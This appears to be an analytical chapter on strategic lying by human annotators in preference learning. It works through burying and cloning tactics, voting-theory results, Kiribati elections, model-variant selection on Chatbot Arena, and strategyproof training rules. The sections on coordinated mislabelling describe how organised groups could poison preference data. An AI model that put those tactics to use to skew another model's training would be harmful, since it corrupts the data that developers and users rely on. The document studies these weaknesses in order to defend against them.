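Labels given by a different criterion changed the reward model a lot, and false labels in the same pattern would have had the same effect. But the bloc here supplied half of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a bloc supplying 2% could change the model, given the noise in ordinary labels.

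### What a liar has to know

Someone who buries A below C takes the risk that C will benefit. The calculation for a single annotator is simple if their share of the labels is small and the training follows the win-rate objective. Let u(y) be the value they put on response y, let π be the policy that training will produce, and let ū be the average value to them of what that policy writes. For any pair, their best label is the response with the higher

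g(y) = (π(y)/μ(y)) · (u(y) − ū).

By the closed form of the policy, raising S(y) by a small amount d changes the annotator's average value by (d/τ) · π(y) · (u(y) − ū). Choosing y over c raises S(y) by s · μ(c), while choosing c raises S(c) by s · μ(y). Dividing both gains by μ(y) · μ(c) and comparing them gives the rule.

The index g is close to zero for any response that the trained policy hardly ever writes, however bad the response is. The best labels therefore put such responses in the middle of the ranking, below the common responses that the annotator finds better than the policy's average output and above the common responses that the annotator finds worse. Burying A below C is an example.

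If the trained policy produces each response as often as it appears in the pool, the index reduces to u(y) − ū and annotators do best by labeling honestly. They can begin to gain by lying as training moves the policy away from the pool, as it does in the three-response example from the first section. In that example, 10% of annotators rank B above A above C. Suppose one of them values B at 1 and C at 0. The table shows which values of A would make burying it benefit this annotator when the starting model gives all three responses equal probability.

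| τ | Policy (A/B/C) | Burying A pays if A is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% / 31% / 10% | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% / 0.1% / 0% | almost 1 |

With weak training, C is still common enough that boosting it hurts the annotator, so only annotators who think A is not much better than C gain by burying A. With strong training, C has practically no chance, and burying A benefits nearly anyone who prefers B to A.

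The annotator therefore needs a rough idea of which responses the trained model will write often and which are too weak to benefit from a few extra wins, but not an exact count of other people's labels. Most annotators can't see even this much, because they get two responses at a time, without the pool shares, the value of τ or anyone else's answers. Someone who tries to promote one particular wording would mostly be guessing.

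Promoting a style is easier. Anyone who uses a released model can see whether it tends to write long or short answers, or which side it takes on a political question, and the same contrast recurs over many prompts. An organised group can also pool what its members see. The people most able to gain by misreporting are therefore those with a lasting interest in one feature of the output, and they need only recognise that feature when it appears.

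### Is the best lie hard to compute?

One reply to these worries is that finding a successful manipulation can be computationally hard. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, proved that it is NP-hard for two voters to work out how to elect their favourite under the Borda count. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger (2011) proved the same in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, even with only three other voters.

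These results are little comfort to developers because they concern the hardest cases, and Davies and colleagues also built approximate methods that found the best manipulation in almost all the random elections they tried. A single voter can use a fast method that finds a successful lie whenever one exists. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each place in turn with any remaining candidate that can take those points without overtaking the favourite. The liars in the burying examples above don't need this method, since they only mark down the one serious rival.

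The hardness also comes from requiring each voter to submit a full ranking, a constraint that pairwise labels lack. Two manipulators who want to keep several rivals' scores low must still assign every score from 0 upwards on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only scoring rule, up to rescaling, that depends solely on the share of people who prefer each option in each pair. Labels that no single ranking could produce therefore count as much as any others.

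Suppose a coalition labels every pair in a pool with equal shares. It labels its favourite the winner of every comparison and splits its labels for each pair of rivals so that no rival overtakes the favourite. This is the same problem as working out whether a sports team can still finish first given the remaining fixtures, and standard network-flow algorithms solve it quickly. If a developer checked each annotator's labels for contradictions, the constraint would partly return, but only for annotators who had seen enough overlapping pairs.

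### Can strategic labels improve the result?

Lehtinen (2007) gives a more interesting defence in *The Borda Rule Is Also Intended for Dishonest Men*. He simulated elections and compared voters who always rank honestly with voters who choose the ballot that maximises their expected benefit, given imperfect information about everyone else. Strategic voting produced higher total welfare on average. The advantage was largest when some types of voters cared more than others, and persisted when only some types voted strategically or when their information was unreliable.

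Honest rankings don't show how strongly annotators feel, but their decisions to misreport can. For example, suppose 60% of annotators value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other 40% value B at 1, A at 0.3 and C at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.72 for A. The pool and the starting model both give A, B and C equal shares, and τ is 0.1.

| Who buries | Policy (A/B/C) | Average value |
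|---|---|---|
| nobody | 66% / 34% / 0.3% | 0.79 |
| the 40% | 33% / 65% / 2% | 0.85 |
| the 60% | 90% / 6% / 3% | 0.71 |
| both groups | 56% / 15% / 29% | 0.54 |

If only the 40% bury, the result is stable by the labelling rule above. The 40% gain a lot by keeping A down, so they keep lying. The 60% barely mind B, and burying it would help C, so they stay honest. The outcome is better on average than under honest reporting, because the lies give weight to the minority's strong preference. In the college-admissions example from the first section, the students who need the Pell Grant could in principle give their preference more weight in the same way.

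This defence fails in the same table if only the 60% bury or if both groups do, because the average value then falls below the honest result. Lehtinen's voters avoid most such mistakes because they have some information about how others will vote, while annotators usually have almost none. His simulations also add up the welfare of the voters themselves, whereas annotators label on behalf of users, many of whom never see a comparison. A paid annotator with no stake in the answer has no strong preference to reveal, while a company with fifty accounts and a product to promote has a strong preference that users don't share. Strategic labels can improve the result when the people who care most are also the model's users and each has the same number of accounts.

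## Have voters and entrants exploited such scoring in practice?

People have exploited Borda-type scoring where they had a clear stake in the result and a good idea of how others would vote. The best-documented cases come from a small parliament and from companies that enter models on a public leaderboard. Researchers know much less about the annotators who supply training data, partly because they can't tell from a single misleading label why the annotator chose it. The label could come from a strategic annotator who lies to make a preferred response more likely, a careless or undecided one who has little preference, or a saboteur who wants to make the model worse and has no favourite response.

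### Elections in Kiribati and Nauru

Benjamin Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas* (2002) reports tactical nomination and tactical voting from at least 1991 in the selection of presidential candidates in Kiribati, a Pacific island state. Parliament chooses which three or four of its members may stand, and the public then elects one of them by plurality. Members made their choice with a shortened Borda count. Each member ranked four nominees, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the other nominees received none.

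The rule rewards both cloning and burying. Suppose that parliament has 40 members, 24 from one party and 16 from another, and that three nominees go forward to the public vote. Each member ranks four people, who get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The larger party nominates three people, and its members take turns ranking each of them first, second and third, giving their last point to someone with no chance. Each of the three gets 72 points, while the smaller party's leader can get at most 64 and so does not reach the public ballot. Any party with more than four sevenths of the seats could do this. Some of its members might honestly rank the opposing leader second, but leaving that name off their ballots is a form of burying that doesn't hurt their own nominees.

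Parliament was unusually well suited to tactical voting because its roughly 40 voters knew each other and had parties to organise them. Reilly's evidence does not show how common false rankings were, because members' true preferences can't be known from their ballots.

Nauru, another Pacific state, has used a relative of the Borda count for parliamentary elections since 1971. Voters rank all the candidates in their constituency, and the candidates receive 1 point, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These weights limit what burying can achieve. In the previous section's contest, where a minority that prefers B buries A below every weak candidate, the minority wins under Borda with m candidates if it is larger than 1/m. Under Nauru's weights, a minority of size q wins when

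q + (1 − q)/2 > (1 − q) + q/m, or q > m/(3m − 2).

The threshold is 43% with three candidates and 36% with ten, and it never falls below a third. The ballots would be the same if the weak candidates were inferior copies of B, so the same limit applies to teaming. These figures are only a guide to Nauru, because each constituency there elects more than one member.

Nauru's rule gives little weight to lower places, which brings it closer to plurality and makes vote splitting a greater risk. Preference learning could not adopt these weights without collecting rankings, because the share of people who prefer each option in each pair doesn't determine the scores.

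### Borda elections in the laboratory

Unlike a historian of Kiribati, an experimenter can set voters' preferences by paying subjects according to which candidate wins. Any ballot that departs from the ranking those payments imply is then either a misreport or a mistake. In *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe (2009) studied Borda elections in the laboratory and varied what subjects knew about the others' votes. They found surprisingly little manipulation, even among subjects who knew that a false ranking would benefit them.

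This experiment is a reason not to assume that annotators lie whenever lying would help them in theory. Many people apparently either don't look for a useful lie or don't want to tell one. But Kiribati's parliament had parties, careers at stake and people telling members how to vote. The laboratory election had none of these, so the experiment is better evidence about individuals acting separately than about an organised group.

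### Many entries from one company

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and give each language model a score, with a 400-point lead meaning 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. Here each model takes the place of a response, and the other models form the reference pool. Companies have a strong interest in how their models rank, because a high rank attracts customers and press coverage.

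Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they liked best. Between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such variants on the main board, and Google had 10. The researchers found no such variants from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the board.

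Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high by chance. If each score has a standard error of e, the highest score among equally good variants exceeds their true value by an average of about 0.56e for two variants, 1.54e for ten and 2.25e for fifty.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered different variants of a larger model, two of which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because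 a company that publishes only the higher score exploits that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20 variants. By the multiples above, these gains require scores with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and it put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

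A rough calculation supports a figure near LMArena's for the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes and win rates near 50%, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. If the published score combines those votes with 3,000 new ones, the overestimate falls to about 7 points, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. The intervals for the two identical copies were wider, roughly ±21 points, and at that precision the best of 27 identical copies would start about 20 points too high.

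Variants usually differ in quality too, and the company keeps the part of the gain that comes from this difference. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error is also 10. The best observed score is then about 22 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that is luck, which disappears with new votes, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena defends this half on the grounds that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The defence is reasonable as long as every company can do the same. LMArena says that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that a permission few people know about is of little use, since only some providers used it.

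A model's advantage with Arena's voters may not carry over to other users. In a statement on Llama 4 that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to optimise for human preference. In such a case the votes are honest and the score may be accurate, but people voted for a different model from the one released to the public.

Extra variants also bring in more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the gain doesn't carry over directly to human votes.

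### How much of this is clone dependence?

None of the gains so far depends on having extra copies in the pool, which is the weakness Tideman described. The company still benefits from selection even if the operators delete every vote on the discarded variants, because it has already learned which one to publish.

| Source of the advantage | Requires voters to depart from Bradley–Terry? | Fades as new votes arrive? |
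|---|---|---|
| Publishing a lucky score | no | yes |
| Publishing a better variant | no | no |
| Collecting more prompts to train on | no | no |
| Clone dependence | yes | only if the copies leave the pool |

If Bradley–Terry describes the votes correctly, adding copies leaves everyone's expected score unchanged, as the earlier section on near-duplicates showed. Evidence of clone dependence on a leaderboard therefore has to show that votes between similar models depart from the fit. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report such a departure in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, based on 1.8 million Arena votes. Contests between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the fitted scores imply, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes within one generation and 1.12 times for models from the same laboratory. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few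 details in which they differ, where one version is often plainly better. The effect survived checks for ties, prompts, topics and timing, and was larger when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and format.

This is the condition for teaming, though the better version probably gains little on a large board. Suppose the factor multiplies the log-odds and a new version is 35 points ahead of an old one. Bradley–Terry then predicts that the new version wins 55% of their contests, and the corrected figure is about 57%. If ten of a hundred equally weighted opponents are old versions like this, the new version's average win rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which adds about one Arena point. If it leads each old version by 100 points, it gains about three points. Picking the best of 27 variants would initially add several times as much through luck.

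A reward model's pool can be far more concentrated than a leaderboard with a hundred entries, so these small figures don't carry over to training. The direction of the effect can also change with the question format. When Bakshi and colleagues gave language-model judges three answers to choose from, a near-copy took votes mostly from its twin, splitting the vote as under plurality. The shift in log-odds was 0.10, which would turn an even contest into roughly 52.5 to 47.5. The shift appeared when they pooled choices over prompts and was weaker within a single prompt.

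Arena now openly lists many closely related models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two settings of Claude Opus 5 to the text leaderboard on the same day in July 2026, and three GPT-5.6 models a few days later. This can happen without any intent to manipulate, since companies sell models in several sizes and settings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes more generally that Elo ratings are vulnerable to redundancy, and adds that users can also submit redundant prompts.

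### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company may test at once, for example at three. Arena's rules dated 30 April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), contain neither requirement. Providers may test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena reports the results to them privately, and they may withdraw a model during testing. A later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms.

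The operators have instead tried to limit the effect of a lucky score. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its public release, and the label stays until enough votes arrive after the release. LMArena had originally promised to apply the label only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A provider that releases a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the model it will release publicly, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it to avoid a bad score.

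These rules deal well with luck, because choosing a variant doesn't bias the fresh votes it then receives. They don't remove the other advantages listed in the table. A company that can afford many variants still finds the one that Arena's voters like best and collects more prompts.

Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted contests in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so a model's share of the traffic should no longer affect the scores. Singh and colleagues had found that some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. If the new weighting gives every pairing of models equal weight, the reference pool is uniform over the entries, and a family with six entries counts six times. The change removes the dependence on sampling frequency described in the section on clustered samples, but not the dependence on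 the number of entries. Clone-invariant ratings would remove the effect of exact copies.

Removing models also changes the pool. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the operators had stopped showing to voters without notice, compared with 47 on the official list. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Old votes on retired models still count, so these models continue to affect the scores of models they were compared with, although newer models are never compared with them.

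### Votes cast to move a ranking

Voters can also try to raise or lower a particular model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that rankings based on preference votes are vulnerable to this, and proposes a modified fit in which each additional repeated or closely clustered comparison has less effect. Like the similarity weights for reward models, this remedy requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

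Small margins make manipulation easier. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies whether removing a small fraction of votes, such as 1%, can change the order of the fitted scores. If a few votes decide which model comes first, a few dishonest votes can too, and operators cannot detect this from the ranking alone.

Arena has responded with several filters. In July 2025 the operators began to discard excess copies of very common prompts, which removed around 10% of votes, and conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its identity, which were less than 4%. In September 2025 they began to remove votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whom they describe as voting arbitrarily. Arbitrary votes add noise, and the filter may also catch some saboteurs, but a strategic voter who answers honestly on most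 prompts should look fairly normal.

Some distortions are unintentional. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests between two models. The operators found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. They added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. Someone who saw only the vote totals might have mistaken the second bias for organised support for one company.

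### What annotators' labels reveal

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how stable annotators' judgements are. They used PRISM, the preference dataset with responses from 21 models, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted one person's ratings of two nearly identical items as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

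The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange in PRISM. They attributed 25 to people who had no real preference, 14 to people who made up their minds on the spot, and most of the rest to problems with the task. All the cases involving greetings and other generic content were among the 25 with no real preference. Strategy is an unlikely explanation for the inconsistent ratings of greetings, since nobody stands to gain from them. On questions that involved values, most people seemed to be weighing different considerations at different times.

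That second pattern is harder to distinguish from strategic behavior, because annotators might also want to steer a model on value-laden questions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

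A group of annotators who wanted a more permissive model, and who rated some harmful prompts as harmless whenever they thought it would matter, would also look both erratic and permissive. The data can't rule out such manipulation but give no positive reason to suspect it, and unsettled opinions are a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, ideology and other characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance. They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

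A consistency filter can even increase the influence of annotators who lie. The people who buried A in the previous section's example would pass the filter because their answers fit a single ranking. If 5 of 100 annotators lie this way and the filter removes 50 honest but inconsistent ones, the liars' share of the labels rises from 5% to 10%.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not look for deliberate misreporting, so their study is not evidence that it is rare. Their data are also ratings of single prompts or responses, while a Borda-style target uses comparisons. To show convincingly that people labelled strategically, researchers would need evidence from outside the labels, such as instructions circulated within a group, or an experiment like Kube and Puppe's, in which researchers know each person's real preferences.

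### Who has a motive?

Paid annotators usually have little to gain from changing a model's answers, but they have a reason to give the labels their employer expects, particularly if the employer checks their work against approved answers. That can distort the data, but it is a different problem from lying to change the result.

Users increasingly supply labels too. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know most about their own questions but have no incentive to answer carefully. They propose to show each user answers from two models, A and B, where A is known to be better on average, and to estimate the user's attentiveness from how often they choose A. If p(x) is the share of people who prefer A's answer to prompt x, a user with attentiveness η chooses A with probability

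½ + η · (p(x) − ½), where η lies between 0 and 1.

A fully attentive user has η = 1, and one who picks labels by coin flip has η = 0. The method then keeps the attentive users' labels.

The model does not account for users who misreport on purpose. Suppose that attentive users choose A 70% of the time. A user with a political cause answers honestly on 90% of prompts and on the other 10% always picks the answer that favours the cause, which comes equally often from A and B. This user chooses A 68% of the time, which implies an attentiveness of 0.9. With 100 labels, the standard error of that 68% is almost 5 percentage points, so the user would be hard to distinguish from an honest one.

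The filter can also remove honest users. Someone who sincerely prefers short answers, and gets them equally often from both models, will choose A half the time and be indistinguishable from someone choosing at random. The main analysis assumes that all users would prefer A equally often if they paid attention. Cai and Li suggest grouping users where that assumption fails, which would help only if the groups matched the differences in taste.

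Unpaid users are more likely than hired annotators to care what the model says, because they use its answers. But each user supplies a tiny share of the labels, and the laboratory results suggest that most people would not bother to lie for so little influence. Organisations, such as a company whose product the model might recommend or a campaign that wants its position to sound reasonable, have a stronger motive. Like the companies on the leaderboard and the parties in Kiribati, they have a lasting interest in the outcome and enough people to coordinate.

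Annotators' motive to vote tactically also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' own judgement to new cases, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. If annotators are applying the designers' judgement, a developer can check their labels against the designers' own. Coyne argues that this check, and measures of agreement between annotators, are out of place where annotators have authority, because their disagreement is legitimate. He likens such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members would have the strongest reason to vote tactically, as Kiribati's legislators did, and the developer would have the least justification for overruling a vote that looked odd.

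## Can the learning rule remove the incentive to lie, and at what cost?

A developer usually can't tell a strategic label from an honest one, and may have no right to overrule it when annotators represent the public. The developer can instead look for a learning rule under which annotators gain nothing by lying. Voting theory shows that such rules are rare. Those that exist train the model weakly, assume that the decision splits into separate questions, or allow some manipulation but limit its effect.

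### Two theorems about strategyproof rules

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take everyone's ranking and return a single winner. If at least three candidates can win and there is no dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, then in some situation a voter gains by submitting a false ranking. Dummett, who defended the Borda count, conjectured this with Robin Farquharson in 1961. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in work published in 1973 and 1975. So replacing the Borda count with the Copeland rule or an instant runoff can change which lies succeed, but some lie will still succeed in some situation.

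A language model does not have to choose a single winner, because it can write different responses with different probabilities. In 1977, Gibbard studied voting rules that use chance, assuming that voters judge a lottery by its average value to them. He proved that any strategyproof rule based on rankings is equivalent to a random choice, with fixed probabilities, among simple rules. Each of these either depends on one voter's ranking alone or is a duple, meaning that only two candidates can win, whatever the ballots.

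If the rule must also choose any candidate that everyone ranks first, the only one left is a random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite. A maximal lottery always chooses a unanimous favourite, but it is not a random dictatorship, because it gave A all the probability in the three-response example, where only 45% of annotators rank A first. It is therefore open to manipulation, even though exact copies don't affect it.

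Both theorems assume that voters may hold any ranking of the candidates. Some of the methods below avoid the theorems by restricting which preferences annotators can have or how responses can vary.

### A lottery proportional to Borda scores

One strategyproof lottery uses the same information as a Borda-style target. Draw two responses independently from the pool, show them to a randomly chosen annotator, and output the one that the annotator prefers. If the two draws are the same response, output that response. Since y can be either draw, the probability of ending up with y is

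π(y) = 2 · μ(y) · S(y).

With equal pool shares, this is proportional to the Borda score. Only two responses can win for any pair, so the procedure is a random choice among duples.

Honesty is best because a label on A against C matters only when the lottery draws that pair and that annotator, and it then decides only between A and C. In the 51–49 example from the section on misreporting, the 49% who rank B above A above C can falsely rank A below C. If they do, with equal pool shares, the lottery changes as follows.

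| Labels from the 49% | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| all honest | 44.7% | 44.2% | 11.1% |
| C chosen over A | 33.8% | 44.2% | 22.0% |

The lie moves 10.9 percentage points from A to C, which the liars like even less than A, and B gains nothing. When training instead picks the response with the highest score, the same lie makes B win, with no downside for the liars.

The lottery's weakness is that it trains the model very little. A Borda score is at most 1, so no response can more than double its share of the pool. In the three-response example, equal shares become 39% for A, 34% for B and 27% for C. Everyone in the 51–49 example ranks C last, yet the lottery outputs it 11% of the time.

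Running the lottery repeatedly would strengthen the training but restore the incentive to lie. Suppose the output of the first round becomes the pool for the second. If the 49% bury A in the first round and then answer honestly, B ends up with 53.7% instead of 48.7%, while A falls from 50.0% to 41.5% and C rises from 1.2% to 4.8%. An annotator who values B at 1 and C at 0 benefits if they value A at less than about 0.58. The first-round lie now also affects the second round, where B faces weaker opponents.

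The lottery also depends on the pool as much as any Borda-style target does. With the 20/20/60 pool, it outputs C 53% of the time. Neither strategyproofness nor independence of clones implies the other.

### Why weak training makes honesty nearly optimal

Training under the win-rate objective behaves like this lottery when the regularisation strength τ is large and the pool matches the starting model. The following derivation is not from a published source, but each step is short enough to check.

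The trained policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(S(y)/τ). When τ is large, exp(S(y)/τ) is close to 1 + S(y)/τ, so

π(y) ≈ π_ref(y) · [1 + (S(y) − S̄)/τ],

where S̄ is the average Borda score of the starting model's responses. Let u(y) be the value an annotator puts on response y, and let ū be the average value to them of what the starting model writes. The trained policy is then worth approximately

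ū + (1/τ) · Σ_y π_ref(y) · (u(y) − ū) · S(y)

to that annotator. As in the section on misreporting, an annotator with a share s of the labels adds s · μ(c) to S(y) by choosing y over c, or s · μ(y) to S(c) by choosing c. The annotator's total gain is therefore a sum over pairs, in which each term depends only on the label for that pair. The benefit of choosing y rather than c is

(s/τ) · [π_ref(y) · μ(c) · (u(y) − ū) − π_ref(c) · μ(y) · (u(c) − ū)].

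If the pool equals the starting model, so that π_ref = μ, the terms with ū cancel and the benefit becomes

(s/τ) · μ(y) · μ(c) · (u(y) − u(c)).

This is positive exactly when the annotator prefers y. To first order in 1/τ, the truthful label is best on every pair, regardless of how others label or how many labels this annotator supplies. The index for small annotators in the section on misreporting leads to the same conclusion when the trained policy matches the pool.

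The approximation also shows how training relates to the lottery. When the pool equals the starting model, S̄ is one half, and the trained policy can be rewritten as

π(y) ≈ (1 − 1/(2τ)) · μ(y) + (1/(2τ)) · 2 · μ(y) · S(y).

Weak training therefore mixes the starting model with the Borda lottery, with weight 1/(2τ) on the lottery. The starting model does not depend on the labels and the lottery is strategyproof, so the mixture is strategyproof too.

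As τ falls, the terms left out of the approximation grow and bring back the incentive to lie. The table uses the three-response example again, with an annotator who values B at 1 and C at 0. The pool and the starting model both give the three responses equal shares.

| τ | Policy (A/B/C) | Burying A pays if A is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.6% / 33.4% / 33.0% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 36% / 34% / 30% | 0.06 |
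| 0.5 | 39% / 34% / 27% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 60% / 31% / 10% | 0.52 |

At τ = 1, only annotators who find A almost as bad as C gain by burying it, and they gain very little. Raising τ tenfold cuts the maximum gain from this lie about a hundredfold, but cuts the influence of honest labels only tenfold. However, the policy at τ = 1 is close to the one that training started from. At τ = 0.5, the policy is almost the same as that of the lottery, which gives annotators no incentive to lie. A developer content with such a mild change could therefore use the lottery instead.

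If the pool differs from the starting model, an annotator can gain by lying no matter how weak the training is. Suppose the pool has equal shares of the three responses, but the starting model writes A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2%. An annotator who values B at 1 and C at 0 gains by burying A whenever they value A at less than 0.89, even as τ grows without limit. The pool contains C far more often than the starting model writes it, so the annotator can use C to pull A down without much risk that the model will write C. This can happen when a developer reuses old comparisons to train a newer model that no longer makes an old mistake.

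Weighting each comparison by how often the starting model would write the two responses, relative to how often they appear in the pool, would restore the match. It would also make the estimate noisier, as similarity weights do.

The result applies only partly to RLHF with a reward model. Bradley–Terry rewards are not a linear function of the labels, so the effect of one label depends on the others. If all the rewards are close together, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, each reward is about four times the Borda score plus a constant, and the derivation applies. When preferences are lopsided, a labeler can gain by lying even if τ is large.

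### What exact strategyproofness can cost

Making honest labelling each labeler's best strategy can severely reduce the quality of the trained policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse k labelers who each judge a fixed set of comparisons. Each labeler's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between labelers. A labeler lies by labelling as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, which depends on how strongly labelers prefer some responses to others as well as on how they rank them.

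They begin by showing that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. Suppose response a scores ½ on both humour and detail, and response b scores ¾ on humour and 0 on detail. One labeler gives humour a weight of 1 and ignores detail, and the other does the reverse. Response a has a total reward of 1 and b has ¾, so a method that maximises the total chooses a. If the first labeler pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, a's apparent total falls to ½ and b wins. The first labeler's true reward rises from ½ to ¾.

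The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. If the second labeler gives each feature a weight of ½, *a* is worth ½ to both labelers, while *b* is worth ¾ to the first and ⅜ to the second, so the method chooses *a*. After the lie, *a* appears to be worth nothing to the first labeler, and the method switches to *b*.

A single liar can also eliminate almost all of the total reward. In a version of their construction with ten labelers, nine each get a reward of about 0.11 from response a, or about 1 in total. The tenth gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Response b also has a large amount of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, b's apparent total rises just above a's and the method chooses b. The real total falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar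 gains only 0.01.

This attack works only if the method lets one annotator claim a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. A Borda-style target ignores preference strength, and one of ten equally active annotators can't move any score by more than 0.1. Ignoring strength therefore gives some protection against exaggeration, but none against burying in a close contest.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least (k − 1)/k, or 0.9 with ten labelers. Collecting more labels does not help, because the argument would hold even if the developer knew everyone's reported preferences exactly.

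The proof treats training as an election by giving every response its own feature. Labelers can then rank the responses in any order, so a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule and the theorems above apply. For a deterministic method, the proof uses a dictator whose favourite everyone else ranks last. For methods that use chance, suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. For example, each might want an answer tailored to their own region but find one general answer nearly as good.

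Always giving the shared second choice would yield an average reward of almost 1. A random dictatorship averages 0.1 because it never gives the shared second choice, which is nobody's favourite. Duples can choose it, but the proof adds many other options that could be the shared second choice, so any fixed set of probabilities must give little weight to at least one of them.

These extra candidates can sharply reduce the Borda lottery's average reward. When the pool contains the ten favourites and the shared second choice in equal shares, the lottery outputs the second choice 16% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.24, more than twice the random dictatorship's. Adding 89 responses that everyone ranks below these eleven reduces the second choice's probability to 2% and the average reward to below 0.04.

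The bound describes the worst arrangement of preferences, and it worsens as k grows only because the construction gives every labeler a different favourite. If most labelers agree on the best answer, a random dictatorship usually picks it. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not show that the loss on a typical prompt would be large.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues respond with a method that gives up exact strategyproofness and makes further assumptions. It works in four steps.

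1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons, assuming that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Put a confidence region around each fit, which contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and do this for every combination of weights within the confidence regions.
4. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over all of these medians is highest.

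The last, pessimistic step guards against policies that look good only because the data contain little information about them. The median discourages lying. Suppose a labeler likes humour and the median weight on humour is negative. Reporting a stronger liking leaves the labeler on the same side of the median, so the median doesn't move. Reporting a dislike can only push it further down.

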